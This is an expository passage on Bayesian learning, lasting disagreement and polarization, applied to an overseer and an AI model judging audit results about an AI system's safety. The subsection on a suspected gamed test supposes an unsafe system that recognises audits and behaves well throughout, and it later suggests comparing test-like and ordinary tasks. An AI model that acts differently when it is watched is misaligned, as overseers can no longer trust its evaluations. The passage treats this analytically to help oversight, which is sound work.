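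They also connect this failure to disagreement. For independent observations, and under some technical conditions, a prior leads to the truth in every case exactly when anyone with any other prior is sure that their forecasts will merge with it. Merging here is weaker than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. It means roughly that the parties come to agree on the average of any quantity that varies smoothly with the data. They can reach this kind of agreement even when absolute continuity fails. But Diaconis and Freedman warn that in problems with very many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

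### When every hypothesis is false

Often neither party's hypotheses include the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under regularity conditions the posterior then becomes confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on which hypotheses the prior includes and on the true source of the data. For independent observations, these are the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to sets of hypotheses that a finite list of parameters cannot describe. Their conditions limit the complexity of the set and require the prior to put enough probability near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

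Parties that consider different hypotheses can therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose half of all fixes fail. The overseer considers only failure rates of 30% and 45%, while the model considers only 55% and 70%. More data will make the overseer increasingly certain of 45% and the model increasingly certain of 55%, because those are the rates closest to the truth that each considers.

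Berk also found that the posterior may never settle when several hypotheses fit equally well. If a party considers only failure rates of 45% and 55% and the true rate is 50%, each failure multiplies the odds of 55% by 1.22 and each success divides them by 1.22. After 10,000 fixes, a typical surplus of 100 failures or successes gives odds of about 500 million to 1 for one of the two rates, and which one is a matter of chance. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proves a similar result for a fair coin and two ranges of bias equally far from the truth. With enough tosses, the party becomes nearly certain of one of the two false ranges, with either range equally likely.

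In that case, two parties who both consider 45% and 55% will usually agree on a false answer. They will keep disagreeing only if they leave out different hypotheses. Autzen gives reasons to think that leaving out the true hypothesis is normal, citing the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who have never seen a social scientist identify a fully correct model in advance.

### Replies to the objection

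The philosopher John Earman, who was sceptical of merging theorems, suggested that decisions about what gets zero probability may help to define a scientific community. Members of one community would then satisfy absolute continuity automatically. Nielsen and Stewart object that this makes the condition true by definition and leaves open whether any actual group of researchers meets it. Shaffer (2008), in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, argues that beliefs within real scientific communities often vary in important ways. The same question applies to an overseer and a model, because training on human writing does not guarantee that the model rules out the same hypotheses as its overseer.

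Another reply is to give every hypothesis some probability. This works for a finite list, as the one-in-a-million prior on the Friday pattern showed, and for some infinite ones. An overseer could number all the repeating patterns and give them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which leaves one half for independent failures. The model in the Friday example would then be sure that the two would come to agree. But the overseer would be less sure of this than before, because the model still gives zero probability to every repeating pattern except one.

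Nobody can follow the advice to give every possibility a positive probability when the possibilities are all the infinite series of successes and failures. At most ten different series can each have a probability of 10% or more, at most a hundred can each have 1% or more, and so on, so all the series with positive probability fit on a numbered list. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can contain every such series. Any prior must therefore give probability zero to nearly all of them, and two parties can give positive probability to different ones.

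Adding hypotheses can even do harm. Diaconis and Freedman describe a prior that always leads to the truth, but that can lead to a false answer once someone mixes in a single distribution in which very large values are unusually common. A careful choice of prior can sometimes avoid this problem. For data that take whole-number values, Freedman found a class of priors that always lead to the truth and can approximate any opinion.

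### What a person and a network might leave out

A person's hypotheses are likely to leave out regularities that are hard to notice or describe. If a fix fails whenever a checksum of its code is divisible by seven, the failures look random to an overseer, who may reasonably assume that each fix has an independent one-in-seven chance of failing. A network that has learned to compute the checksum could predict each failure.

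A language model is unlikely to assign a probability of exactly zero to any finite log, because its last step normally gives every possible next word a positive probability. That meets the condition Nielsen and Stewart keep, but not the one they relax. Such a model could still never learn a certain pattern, just as the party that always forecasts 50% never learns a failure rate. Unless it keeps notes, it may also miss patterns that span more of the log than fits in its prompt, such as a server fault that recurs once a year.

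People can reconsider a hypothesis they had given zero probability, which the theorems assume they never do. After twenty failed Fridays, most overseers would think of the Friday pattern and start to take it seriously, although Bayes' rule cannot raise its probability from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it a flaw in standard models that parties never question their assumptions, however strong the evidence against them.

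Diaconis and Freedman recommend looking for such blind spots before the data arrive. Their "what if" method is to imagine a set of results, compute the posterior, and revise the prior if the posterior looks unreasonable. An overseer could ask what they should believe if every Friday fix failed for a year, then give the model an invented log showing that pattern and see whether its forecasts change.

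## The case that agreement fails when parties are unsure what evidence means

In the lasting disagreements of the previous section, at least one party gave zero probability to something that was true or that the other thought possible. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two parties who satisfy absolute continuity and see all the same evidence can still disagree forever about the question they care about if they are unsure how the evidence bears on it.

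Suppose a team audits an AI system repeatedly, and an overseer and a separate model that advises the overseer see whether the system passes each audit. They want to know whether the system is safe (state A) or not (state B). In the standard analysis, both parties know how often safe and unsafe systems pass, say 90% and 60% of the time, so they can learn the state from a long enough log of results. Acemoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that the parties know these rates. Each party instead considers one range of pass rates likely for a safe system and another likely for an unsafe one, and gives at least a little probability to every other rate in both states.

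### What an endless log is worth

Let f_A(r) be the probability density that a party gives to a long-run pass rate of r if the system is safe, and f_B(r) the density if it is not. A density is probability per unit of pass rate, so a density of 2 across a band 0.1 wide amounts to a probability of 0.2. If k of the first n audits are passes, the likelihood of that record under A is an average over all the rates a safe system might have:

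P(k passes in n given A) = ∫ P(k passes in n given rate r) × f_A(r) dr

As n grows, the first factor becomes a narrow peak around the observed rate k/n, because any other rate makes the record very improbable. The density f_A hardly changes across such a narrow peak, so the integral comes close to f_A(k/n) times the area under the peak. That area is 1/(n + 1) in both states, so it cancels when we divide the likelihood under A by the likelihood under B. If the observed rate settles at ρ, the odds approach

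P(A given the log) / P(B given the log) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)]

In the standard analysis, the likelihood ratio grows without limit as the log gets longer. Here it converges to f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ), the same ratio that a single observation of ρ would give. Because this limit is finite and above zero, even an endless log does not completely remove the prior's influence.

Suppose the overseer starts with a 10% probability that the system is safe and the model starts with 90%, but they agree about how to interpret the audit. If the system is safe, both spread 95% of their belief about its pass rate evenly over 0.85 to 0.95. If it is unsafe, they spread 95% evenly over 0.55 to 0.65. In each case they spread the other 5% evenly over 0 to 1, in case the audit does not work as they think. The density is 0.95/0.1 + 0.05 = 9.55 inside the expected band and 0.05 outside it.

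| Long-run pass rate | Likelihood ratio, safe to unsafe | Overseer's probability of "safe" | Model's probability of "safe" | Both parties' forecast of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 to 191 | 0.06% | 4.5% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 1 to 1 | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 191 to 1 | 95.5% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 1 to 1 | 10% | 90% | 99% |

The parties end up fairly close together if the rate is 0.90, but if it is 0.75 their beliefs stay where they began, however many audits they see, because that rate is equally unlikely in both states. Before the audits start, each party thinks there is about a 4% chance that the rate will fall outside both bands and leave its beliefs unchanged.

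Under the standard analysis, the parties would have agreed at 0.75, but on a false pass rate, like the parties in the earlier example who considered only 45% and 55%. If both parties were certain that the rate was exactly 90% or 60%, then 750 passes in 1,000 audits would favour "unsafe" by about 3 × 10^18 to 1, while 780 passes would favour "safe" by about 80,000 to 1. Liang calls such fixed beliefs about the source of the evidence "dogmatic".

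### The same forecasts, different conclusions

The overseer and the model in the table agree about the next audit at every pass rate. After a long log with a pass rate of 0.75, each believes the system's true rate is close to 0.75 whether or not the system is safe, so each forecasts a 75% chance of a pass. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees this agreement, but it doesn't guarantee agreement about safety, which no record of audits can settle. Vovk's sceptics could not expose either party by betting on the audits, because their forecasts are the same.

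*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Experts with access to the same data disagreed, and those who believed the weapons existed presumably saw contrary evidence from inspectors and journalists as biased. Agreeing on how often news about the weapons would appear would not have settled whether they existed, which was the question that mattered. Similarly, forecasting audit results is useful to an overseer mainly as a guide to how the system will behave when nobody is auditing it.

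### When only the overseer suspects a gamed test

So far the parties have differed only in their priors about the state, but they can also differ about the likelihoods. Suppose the overseer thinks that an unsafe system might recognise the audit and behave well throughout. For an unsafe system, the overseer now gives 75% probability to the band from 0.55 to 0.65, 20% to near-perfect rates between 0.98 and 1, and 5% to the whole range as before. The model's beliefs do not change.

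If the system then passes 99% of its audits, the overseer's density for that pass rate is 0.05 under "safe" and 0.2/0.02 + 0.05 = 10.05 under "unsafe". The likelihood ratio is 201 to 1 in favour of "unsafe", so the overseer's probability of "safe" falls from 10% to 0.06%. For the model, that pass rate was equally unlikely in both states, so its probability of "safe" stays at 90%.

This disagreement would arise even if both parties had the same prior about safety. If both had started at 50%, the overseer would have ended at 0.5% and the model at 50%. The dispute would not appear at other pass rates. At 0.90, both still multiply their odds of "safe" by 191.

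### Small doubts that keep parties apart

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as a party's doubt about the audit's pass rates shrinks towards zero, its probability of learning the true state approaches 1. If the parties share the same two bands, they also come to agree. If their bands differ, shrinking the leftover 5% may not end the disagreement, because each party can be nearly certain that it will learn the truth without being at all confident that the other will.

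Suppose the overseer expects a pass rate between 0.89 and 0.90 from a safe system and between 0.59 and 0.60 from an unsafe one, while the model expects 0.90 to 0.91 and 0.60 to 0.61. In each case, both parties put 99% of their probability on the expected band and spread the other 1% evenly over all rates. A rate inside one of a party's bands then gives that party a likelihood ratio of about 9,900 to 1 in favor of the matching conclusion, safe or unsafe. If the rate falls outside both of its bands, the ratio is 1 and the party learns nothing about whether the system is safe.

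The overseer is therefore about 99% sure that it will learn whether the system is safe, and just as sure that the model will remain at 90%. The model expects to learn the truth while the overseer remains at 10%. Both expect the gap between them to grow from 80 percentage points to an average of about 82. Narrower bands and a smaller leftover do not help as long as the bands do not overlap.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding a vanishingly small doubt to any standard model can make both parties almost sure that a substantial disagreement will last. This holds even for a model in which both parties are certain of the same two pass rates. If their priors about the state differ, the disagreement lasts at every possible long-run rate.

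These expectations can affect what the parties do before any evidence arrives. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer and a seller consider an asset that pays 1 in state A and nothing in state B. The buyer gives A a probability of 2/3 and the seller gives it 1/3, so the buyer can buy the asset now for 1/3 and expect to gain 1/3. But if the buyer expects to learn the state and expects the seller to learn nothing, it is better to wait. The buyer sees a 2/3 chance of learning that the asset pays 1 and still being able to buy it for 1/3, so the expected gain from waiting is 4/9.

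The theorem shows only that some small doubts have this effect. The example with narrow bands also requires the overseer to treat a rate of 89.5% as near proof of safety and a rate of 90.5% as no evidence at all, which few people would do. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their starkest results need likelihood ratios that change this abruptly, so they also examine smoother beliefs.

### Thick and thin tails

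With smooth beliefs, the outcome depends on the tails, meaning how quickly a party's density falls as the pass rate moves away from the one it expects. Suppose the overseer expects a pass rate of 0.90 from a safe system and 0.60 from an unsafe one, while the model expects 0.80 and 0.50. The system's pass rate turns out to be 0.60, so the overseer becomes almost certain that it is unsafe. The model did not expect 0.60 from either kind of system, but that rate is closer to the one it expects from an unsafe system (0.10 away) than from a safe one (0.20 away).

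If the model's densities are normal curves, which have thin tails, this difference becomes decisive as the model's doubt shrinks. The likelihood ratio in favour of "unsafe" is about 400 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 2 × 10^16 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is enough to make the model agree with the overseer.

If the model's densities have thick tails that fall with the square of the distance, doubling the distance cuts the density to a quarter. The ratio is then about 4 to 1 against "safe" and stays there however small the doubt becomes. A model that started at 90% "safe" ends at 69%, while the overseer ends near zero.

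A party that is unsure how far to trust its own estimate of the pass rate may have a thick-tailed distribution without intending to, because a normal curve whose width is uncertain becomes a t-distribution, which has thick tails. In this smooth case, however, a small difference between the pass rates the two parties expect leaves only a small final disagreement, which shrinks to zero as the difference does.

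### Agreement that does not last

The parties may agree closely for a long time before they disagree permanently. The table uses the narrow bands again, for a system that passes exactly 90.5% of its audits. That rate is within the model's band for a safe system and just outside the overseer's.

| Audits | Overseer's probability of "safe" | Model's probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
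| 200 | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 98.2% | over 99.99% |
| 50,000 | 17% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 10% | over 99.99% |

After 1,000 audits, chance moves the observed rate by about one percentage point, so the overseer cannot tell 90.5% from the 89% to 90% it expected of a safe system. After 50,000 audits, chance moves the rate by only about 0.13 points. The overseer can then tell that 90.5% is outside the range it expected, and the evidence that had persuaded it no longer does.

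Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a small enough doubt can make this middle period of close agreement arbitrarily long, provided that the parties would agree if they had no doubt. Few real audits run to 50,000 trials, so an overseer may never see opinions diverge again. But the period can also be short. In the paper's simulation, the parties start at 1/3 and 2/3 and know the pass rates to about three digits, yet their expected disagreement begins to grow rapidly after about 30 observations.

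### Does everyone know which way the evidence points?

One objection is that passing an audit is evidence of safety, so more passes should never make anyone less confident. If both parties are certain that a safe system passes at least 80% of the time and an unsafe one at most 70%, no long-run pass rate is possible for both kinds of system. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that each party is then sure to learn whether the system is safe, and that the two are sure to agree if they also share the same view of which pass rates are possible for a safe system and which for an unsafe one.

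Knowing the direction is not enough without that second condition. Suppose both parties are certain that a safe system passes at least 75% of its audits. One is certain that an unsafe system passes at most 25%, and the other that it passes at most 0.1%. If the system passes 200 audits out of 1,000, the first party concludes that it is unsafe. The second party thought this record practically impossible whether the system was safe or unsafe, but it is more than 10^90 times more likely for a system that passes 75% of the time than for one that passes 0.1%. The second party therefore becomes certain that the system is safe.

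Acemoglu and colleagues also doubt that people should be certain which way evidence points. They imagine a university president deciding on a promotion in an unfamiliar field. The head of department explains that one journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three articles in it. Two more would make the president more inclined to promote the candidate, but 2,000 would make the president doubt the description of the journal. Similarly, finding nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, while finding it everywhere in a country suggests a faulty detector.

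The examples support the overseer who distrusts a 99% pass rate. Whether such distrust is reasonable in a particular case depends on how often unsafe systems actually pass nearly every audit. The fragility result still holds in a weaker form if a higher pass rate never counts against safety. Each party then gives lasting disagreement a substantial probability instead of near certainty.

### Bias in the source

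Acemoglu and colleagues do not say why the parties are unsure what the evidence means. Suen (2025) gives one reason in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, which is that the source may be biased. In Suen's model, each observation is the sum of the true state, a fixed but unknown bias, and random noise. Averaging removes the noise but not the bias, so everyone eventually learns the sum of the state and the bias, but not either one separately.

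Suppose an automated grader scores a system's safety, and its scores average 80 over a long run. The overseer expected a true safety level of 50 and the model expected 80. Both think the grader is probably unbiased, but neither is sure. If a party's uncertainty about the bias is independent of its uncertainty about safety, its final estimate of safety is

initial estimate + [V_s / (V_s + V_b)] × (average score − score it expected)

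where V_s is the variance of its initial belief about safety and V_b the variance of its belief about the bias. With a standard deviation of 10 for each, the fraction is one half. The overseer attributes half of the 30-point surprise to safety and half to a generous grader, and ends at 65. The model is not surprised and stays at 80, so half of the initial gap remains forever. If the standard deviation for the bias is 20, the fraction falls to one fifth and the overseer ends at 56.

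Doubt about the grader is enough to sustain the disagreement, even if the grader is unbiased and both parties' best guess is that it is. A dispute about the grader can also create a disagreement about safety where there was none. If both parties expected 50 but the overseer thought the grader inflated scores by 20 points, the overseer would end at 55 and the model at 65. Suen also finds cases where estimates move away from the truth or where two parties move in opposite directions. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement* is less informative about movement in opposite directions because, as *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) notes, it deals with the size of disagreements and not their direction.

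### Tracking one belief at a time

So far, the parties have updated their beliefs perfectly. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2019) studies parties who take a shortcut when several things are unknown at once. Suppose a coding system has a writer and a checker, each of which may be good or bad. A good component succeeds 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. The log shows only how many of the two components succeeded on each task.

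A result of 2 is evidence that both components are good, and a result of 0 is evidence that both are bad. Loh and Phelan call a result of 1 "equivocal" because either component could have been the one that succeeded. After such a result, a full Bayesian would remember that if the writer is good, the checker is probably bad. Loh and Phelan's parties instead keep only one probability for each component and treat the two components as independent whenever a new result arrives.

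Someone who starts with 60% for the writer and 40% for the checker therefore thinks a 1 is more likely to be the writer's success, and moves to 63.4% and 36.6%. The next 1 then seems even more likely to be the writer's. If exactly one component is good, this person eventually becomes certain that it is the writer, while someone who started with 40% and 60% becomes certain that it is the checker. A full Bayesian who started at 60% and 40% would settle at about 69% for the writer, because no one can tell from the log which component is good.

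If the components' success rates differed slightly, the full Bayesian would eventually find out which one was good, but the party that takes the shortcut might still become certain of the wrong answer. The shortcut does no lasting harm when both components are good or both are bad, because results of 2 or 0 are then common enough for everyone to learn the truth.

Loh and Phelan cite experiments in which many people neglected correlations of this kind. A model could make the same mistake if it kept brief notes with a separate confidence level for each component and discarded the log. In their 2018 draft, Loh and Phelan suggest either keeping track of the combinations or interpreting several results together, which makes the error less likely.

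### What an overseer could measure

Before the audits begin, the overseer and the model can each write down a likelihood ratio for how strongly a long-run pass rate of 60%, 75%, 90% or 99% would favour "safe" over "unsafe". A longer log will not bring them to agree where both ratios are near 1. If their ratios differ, they disagree about what the audit results mean, and they can look for evidence to settle that question.

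To estimate f_A and f_B, the overseer needs to audit many systems whose state is already known, such as systems in which engineers have deliberately planted a fault. f_A and f_B describe how pass rates vary among safe systems and among unsafe ones, while more audits of the same system only measure that system's pass rate more exactly.

Testing a fairly small number of known unsafe systems can settle a large dispute. If 20% of unsafe systems scored above 98%, as the suspicious overseer believed, there would be only about a 1% chance that none of 20 tested systems would score that high. Measuring the tails of the score distributions takes far more systems. If none of the 20 scores above 98%, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of unsafe systems do. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 systems, again with none scoring above 98%.

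The known systems must also resemble the one in question. A system with a planted fault may not recognise when it is being audited, so the overseer should also compare pass rates on tasks that look like tests with those on tasks that look like ordinary work.

The overseer can reduce doubt about a grader's bias by checking the grader on work whose correct score is known. In the example from Suen's model, reducing the standard deviation of the bias from 10 points to 2 would cut the lasting gap from 15 points to about 1. In the example with two components, logging each component's result separately would remove the ambiguity.

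How the results reach the overseer also matters. Huang (2024), in *Learning about Informativeness*, shows that an observer who sees a source's raw signals eventually learns whether the source is informative, while one who sees only the decisions others base on those signals may never learn this. An overseer should therefore ask for the audit results as well as the decisions based on them.

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) analyses a further problem, which arises when an overseer relies on summaries of summaries. Suppose many independent reports of "safe" or "unsafe" each pass through 20 steps, and every step, including the original test, reverses the message 10% of the time. About 50.6% of the final reports will be "safe" if the system is safe, and 49.4% if it is not. An overseer who knows the error rates exactly can still learn the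 truth from enough reports. But if the steps turn "unsafe" into "safe" 10.23% of the time and "safe" into "unsafe" 9.77% of the time, an unsafe system also produces about 50.6% "safe" reports, so an overseer who does not know which error rates apply cannot tell whether the system is safe.

Slight doubt about the error rates can therefore make even an unlimited number of distant reports almost worthless. It can also lead two parties with a common prior to disagree if one is close to the original results and the other is far away. Jackson and colleagues propose removing the errors or learning how common they are. An overseer who can see the reports after each step can estimate the error rates from how the share of "safe" reports changes.

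## When the same evidence moves two parties further apart

In the example of the gamed test, a 99% pass rate made the overseer less confident that the system was safe and left the model's view unchanged. A single piece of evidence can also move both parties in opposite directions. Psychologists long took this polarization as a sign of bad reasoning. If they were right, an overseer who saw it happen would know that at least one party had misused the evidence.

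### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, they read a short statement of the result, then a fuller account with criticisms. After each step they rated how far their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

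Both groups rated the study they agreed with as higher in quality than the other, supporters by 3.1 points and opponents by 1.8. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Ross and the psychologist Craig Anderson wrote in 1982 that such behaviour stands "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence.

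Lord and colleagues considered the sceptical ratings acceptable, because people may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts what they have good reason to believe, such as a report of a herbal cure for cancer. They objected that the students judged the studies by their existing beliefs and then used the studies to strengthen those beliefs.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern. They think the design is misleading because everyone read the same mixed pair of studies, which left no comparison group. In their larger experiment, they randomly varied how many studies on each side people read, and asked people to rate their beliefs on a seven-point scale before and after reading. Each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about 0.5 points and liberals'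 by about 0.2. Each study in favour raised liberals' belief by 0.3 points and conservatives' by 0.1, although the conservatives' rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

They also report that no replication has found polarization when researchers measured attitudes before and after people saw the evidence, instead of asking people how much their attitudes had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently. Polarization is therefore probably rarer than the original experiment suggests.

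### Opposite likelihood ratios

Under Bayes' rule, evidence raises a party's probability for a claim if the likelihood ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. Suppose the overseer's probability for claim A is no higher than the model's, and neither is 0 or 1. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence E then moves the overseer down and the model up exactly when

P(E given A) / P(E given not-A) < 1 for the overseer, and > 1 for the model.

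The condition applies to any finite body of evidence, because a whole log can be treated as one event. The parties do not need extreme priors, and they may even start in agreement.

One of their examples, which uses a coin, can easily be adapted to oversight. Suppose an overseer and a model both give a 50% probability to "the task succeeded". They then get a report of the outcome through a channel that is either honest or always reports the opposite of the truth. The overseer gives a 10% probability to the channel being honest, and the model gives 90%. Both think the channel's honesty doesn't depend on whether the task succeeded.

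The channel now reports success, so either the task succeeded and the channel is honest, or the task failed and the channel is dishonest.

| | Overseer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of this report if the task succeeded | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of this report if the task failed | 90% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Probability of success after the report | 10% | 90% |

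After one report, the overseer and the model have gone from complete agreement about the task to a gap of 80 percentage points. A report of failure would have produced the same gap in reverse, with the overseer at 90% and the model at 10%. Statisticians who represent one person's uncertainty by a set of probabilities use the term "dilation" for the corresponding effect, in which the range of probabilities widens whatever the result.

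However, the parties' overall disagreement has stayed the same. They already differed by 80 points about the channel, so the total variation distance between them was 0.8 before the report and is still 0.8 afterwards. The report has only extended their disagreement about the channel to the task. In other examples from Nielsen and Stewart, the overall distance grows, in one case from 0.29 to 0.33.

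If half of all tasks succeed, further reports will not help, because honest and dishonest channels both report success half the time. But checking one task directly would show whether the channel is honest and bring the parties into agreement. This remedy fails if either party is wrongly certain about the channel, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

### When polarization is impossible

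The overseer and the model disagreed about how probable a report of success was if the task had succeeded. If they had agreed on that, and on how probable the report was if the task had failed, they would have had the same likelihood ratio and moved in the same direction. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) extends this result to any quantity with a finite number of ordered values, such as the number of serious bugs in a program. The extension requires that the parties consider the same values possible and agree on how likely the evidence is under each.

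They define polarization using stochastic dominance. One belief is higher than another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as much probability to values above that threshold, and more for at least one threshold. Polarization occurs when the higher belief moves up and the lower belief moves down.

To see why this is impossible, suppose the overseer expects many bugs and the model expects few. A party raises its probability for a given number of bugs exactly when the evidence is more likely under that number than the party expected overall. For the model to move down, its probability for the lowest number must not fall and its probability for the highest must not rise, so the evidence must be at least as likely under the lowest number as under the highest. For the overseer to move up, the evidence must be at least as likely under the highest number as under the lowest. Both conditions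 can hold only if the evidence is equally likely under the two extremes and exactly as likely as each party expected, and then neither party's probability for either extreme changes. The same argument applies to the next numbers in from each end, and so on until none are left, so neither party moves.

The parties' expected values can still move apart. Suppose the overseer gives probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% to zero, one and two bugs, while the model gives 40%, 40% and 20%. They then learn that the bugs come in pairs, which rules out exactly one. The overseer's expected number of bugs rises from 1.2 to 1.33 and the model's falls from 0.8 to 0.67. But both now consider two bugs more probable than before, so this isn't polarization in the stricter sense.

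Baliga and colleagues explain real polarization as the result of a departure from Bayes' rule. The parties in their model dislike uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, so they hedge their predictions. To keep following the plan that seemed best at the start, they must update differently from a Bayesian, which can move them further apart.

### Side questions that reverse the evidence

Parties who follow Bayes' rule can also polarize if the evidence depends on more than one unknown. In the reporting example, both parties would assign the same probability to a report if they knew the outcome and whether the channel was honest. They disagree only about whether the channel is honest, and the answer reverses what the report implies about the outcome.

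*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the stronger player and the other that Jones is, because they have different beliefs about who is playing white.

Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two parties further apart, using models with a hypothesis, a piece of evidence and one other variable. The parties agree on how the three are connected and differ only in their priors. If everything they disagree about can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, their beliefs about the hypothesis must move in the same direction. Otherwise, their beliefs can move in opposite directions. In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, the parties moved apart in about 5 to 12% of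 cases, so the effect does not require carefully chosen numbers.

The death-penalty experiment could fit this pattern. Suppose that 90% of studies reach the right answer when the expert consensus is right, but only half do when it is wrong, because researchers are biased towards the consensus. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80% sure that most experts think it does not. Two conflicting studies are more likely if the consensus is wrong, so they raise her confidence that the death penalty deters murder to 88%. Bob holds the opposite views on both questions, and his probability that it deters murder falls from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out that the Stanford students reasoned this way.

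In a more direct test of the idea, 417 people diagnosed a patient. A chart showed how common four diseases were among earlier patients with the same symptoms. The diseases fell into two classes, one more common than the other. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results.

In one condition, the test result favouring the less common class indicated a rare disease, so it was probably wrong and participants should have become more certain of the common class. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. In another condition, participants should have become less certain, and 63% did, compared with 39% in the control group. The priors influenced how people used the mixed evidence, but many still did not respond as Bayes' rule requires.

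A side question explains how two people can diverge, but not why whole groups do. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) discusses a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which people read about a false alarm that briefly put the United States on heightened readiness for nuclear war. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more confident that it was safe, and opponents became less confident. Either response is reasonable, depending on whether a person cares more about the safeguards that caught the error or the warning system that made it. But if people's views on that side question were unrelated to their views on deterrence, the pairs who moved closer together would offset those who moved apart, and the groups would not diverge overall.

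Benoît and Dubra argue that most participants had already formed their opinions from similar incidents. People who cared most about safeguards had supported deterrence because they found those incidents reassuring, and the new article reassured them again. Benoît and Dubra also prove a result about groups in which everyone has seen the same earlier evidence. In such a group, new evidence can make every believer more confident in a claim and every doubter less confident in it only if the side question reverses the meaning of the new evidence and affected the earlier evidence in a similar way.

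Overseers who have read many reports of a monitor catching a coding agent's mistakes could split over the next one for the same reason. The split would be more likely the more of these reports they had read, because the earlier reports would have sorted them more thoroughly. A new kind of evidence, such as a direct test of the agent without the monitor, would be less likely to divide them in the same way.

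### Diverging on every question at once

So far, the parties have polarized on one question because they disagreed about another. Tuval Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* shows that they can also move apart on every question they are considering. Its example concerns economic and immigration policy, but the same numbers can describe a system that may be reliable or unreliable at coding and at research. Suppose the parties learn that one component does both kinds of work, so the system is reliable at both or at neither, but they don't learn which.

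| Coding | Research | Overseer before | Overseer after | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Reliable | Reliable | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

The overseer's probability that the system is reliable at coding falls from 37.5% to 25%, while the model's rises from 62.5% to 75%. The same happens for research. More evidence of this kind would not change either party's probabilities, so they would keep disagreeing until they saw evidence about reliability itself.

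When there are two questions with two answers each, only evidence that the answers go together can cause lasting polarization on both. With more possible answers, other evidence can also cause it, but that evidence must not clearly favour high or low values overall or pair high values on one question with low values on the other. In the example, learning that the system was reliable at exactly one kind of work would have brought both parties to 50% on each question.

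This polarization has limits. In the table, both parties' probability that the system is reliable at both tasks doubles, so they move in the same direction on that claim. Danenberg proves that one observation can make the parties also diverge on claims of this kind, but an endless series of independent observations from the same source cannot. In the long run, such evidence rules out some combinations and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so both parties' probabilities for each remaining combination rise.

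In a still stronger kind of polarization, the parties would diverge on every claim that becomes more likely as the system improves, including "reliable at one task or more". No observation can produce this, for much the same reason as with the bugs. These limits assume that the parties agree on how likely the evidence is under every combination. If an overseer and a model diverged in a way these limits rule out, they would have to disagree about those likelihoods or depart from Bayes' rule.

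### Polarization that people can predict

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst objects that standard Bayesian models miss an important feature of real polarization, that people can often predict how their own opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no opinion on whether philosophers were right to distinguish truths of meaning from truths of fact, but he knew that most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it. He could therefore predict what he would come to believe at each university, even though his choice of university was not evidence about the distinction.

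A standard Bayesian cannot expect to move in a particular direction. Before seeing whether E is true, the party's expected posterior for H is

P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E) = P(H)

because the two products are the probabilities of "H and E" and "H and not-E", which together make up all the ways H can be true. This is the martingale property, which the likelihood ratio also had in the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, illustrates it with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time. Heads has a probability of 60% and would lower the probability that the coin is fair to 41.7%. Tails has a probability of 40% and would raise it to 62.5%. The weighted average is 50%, where it started.

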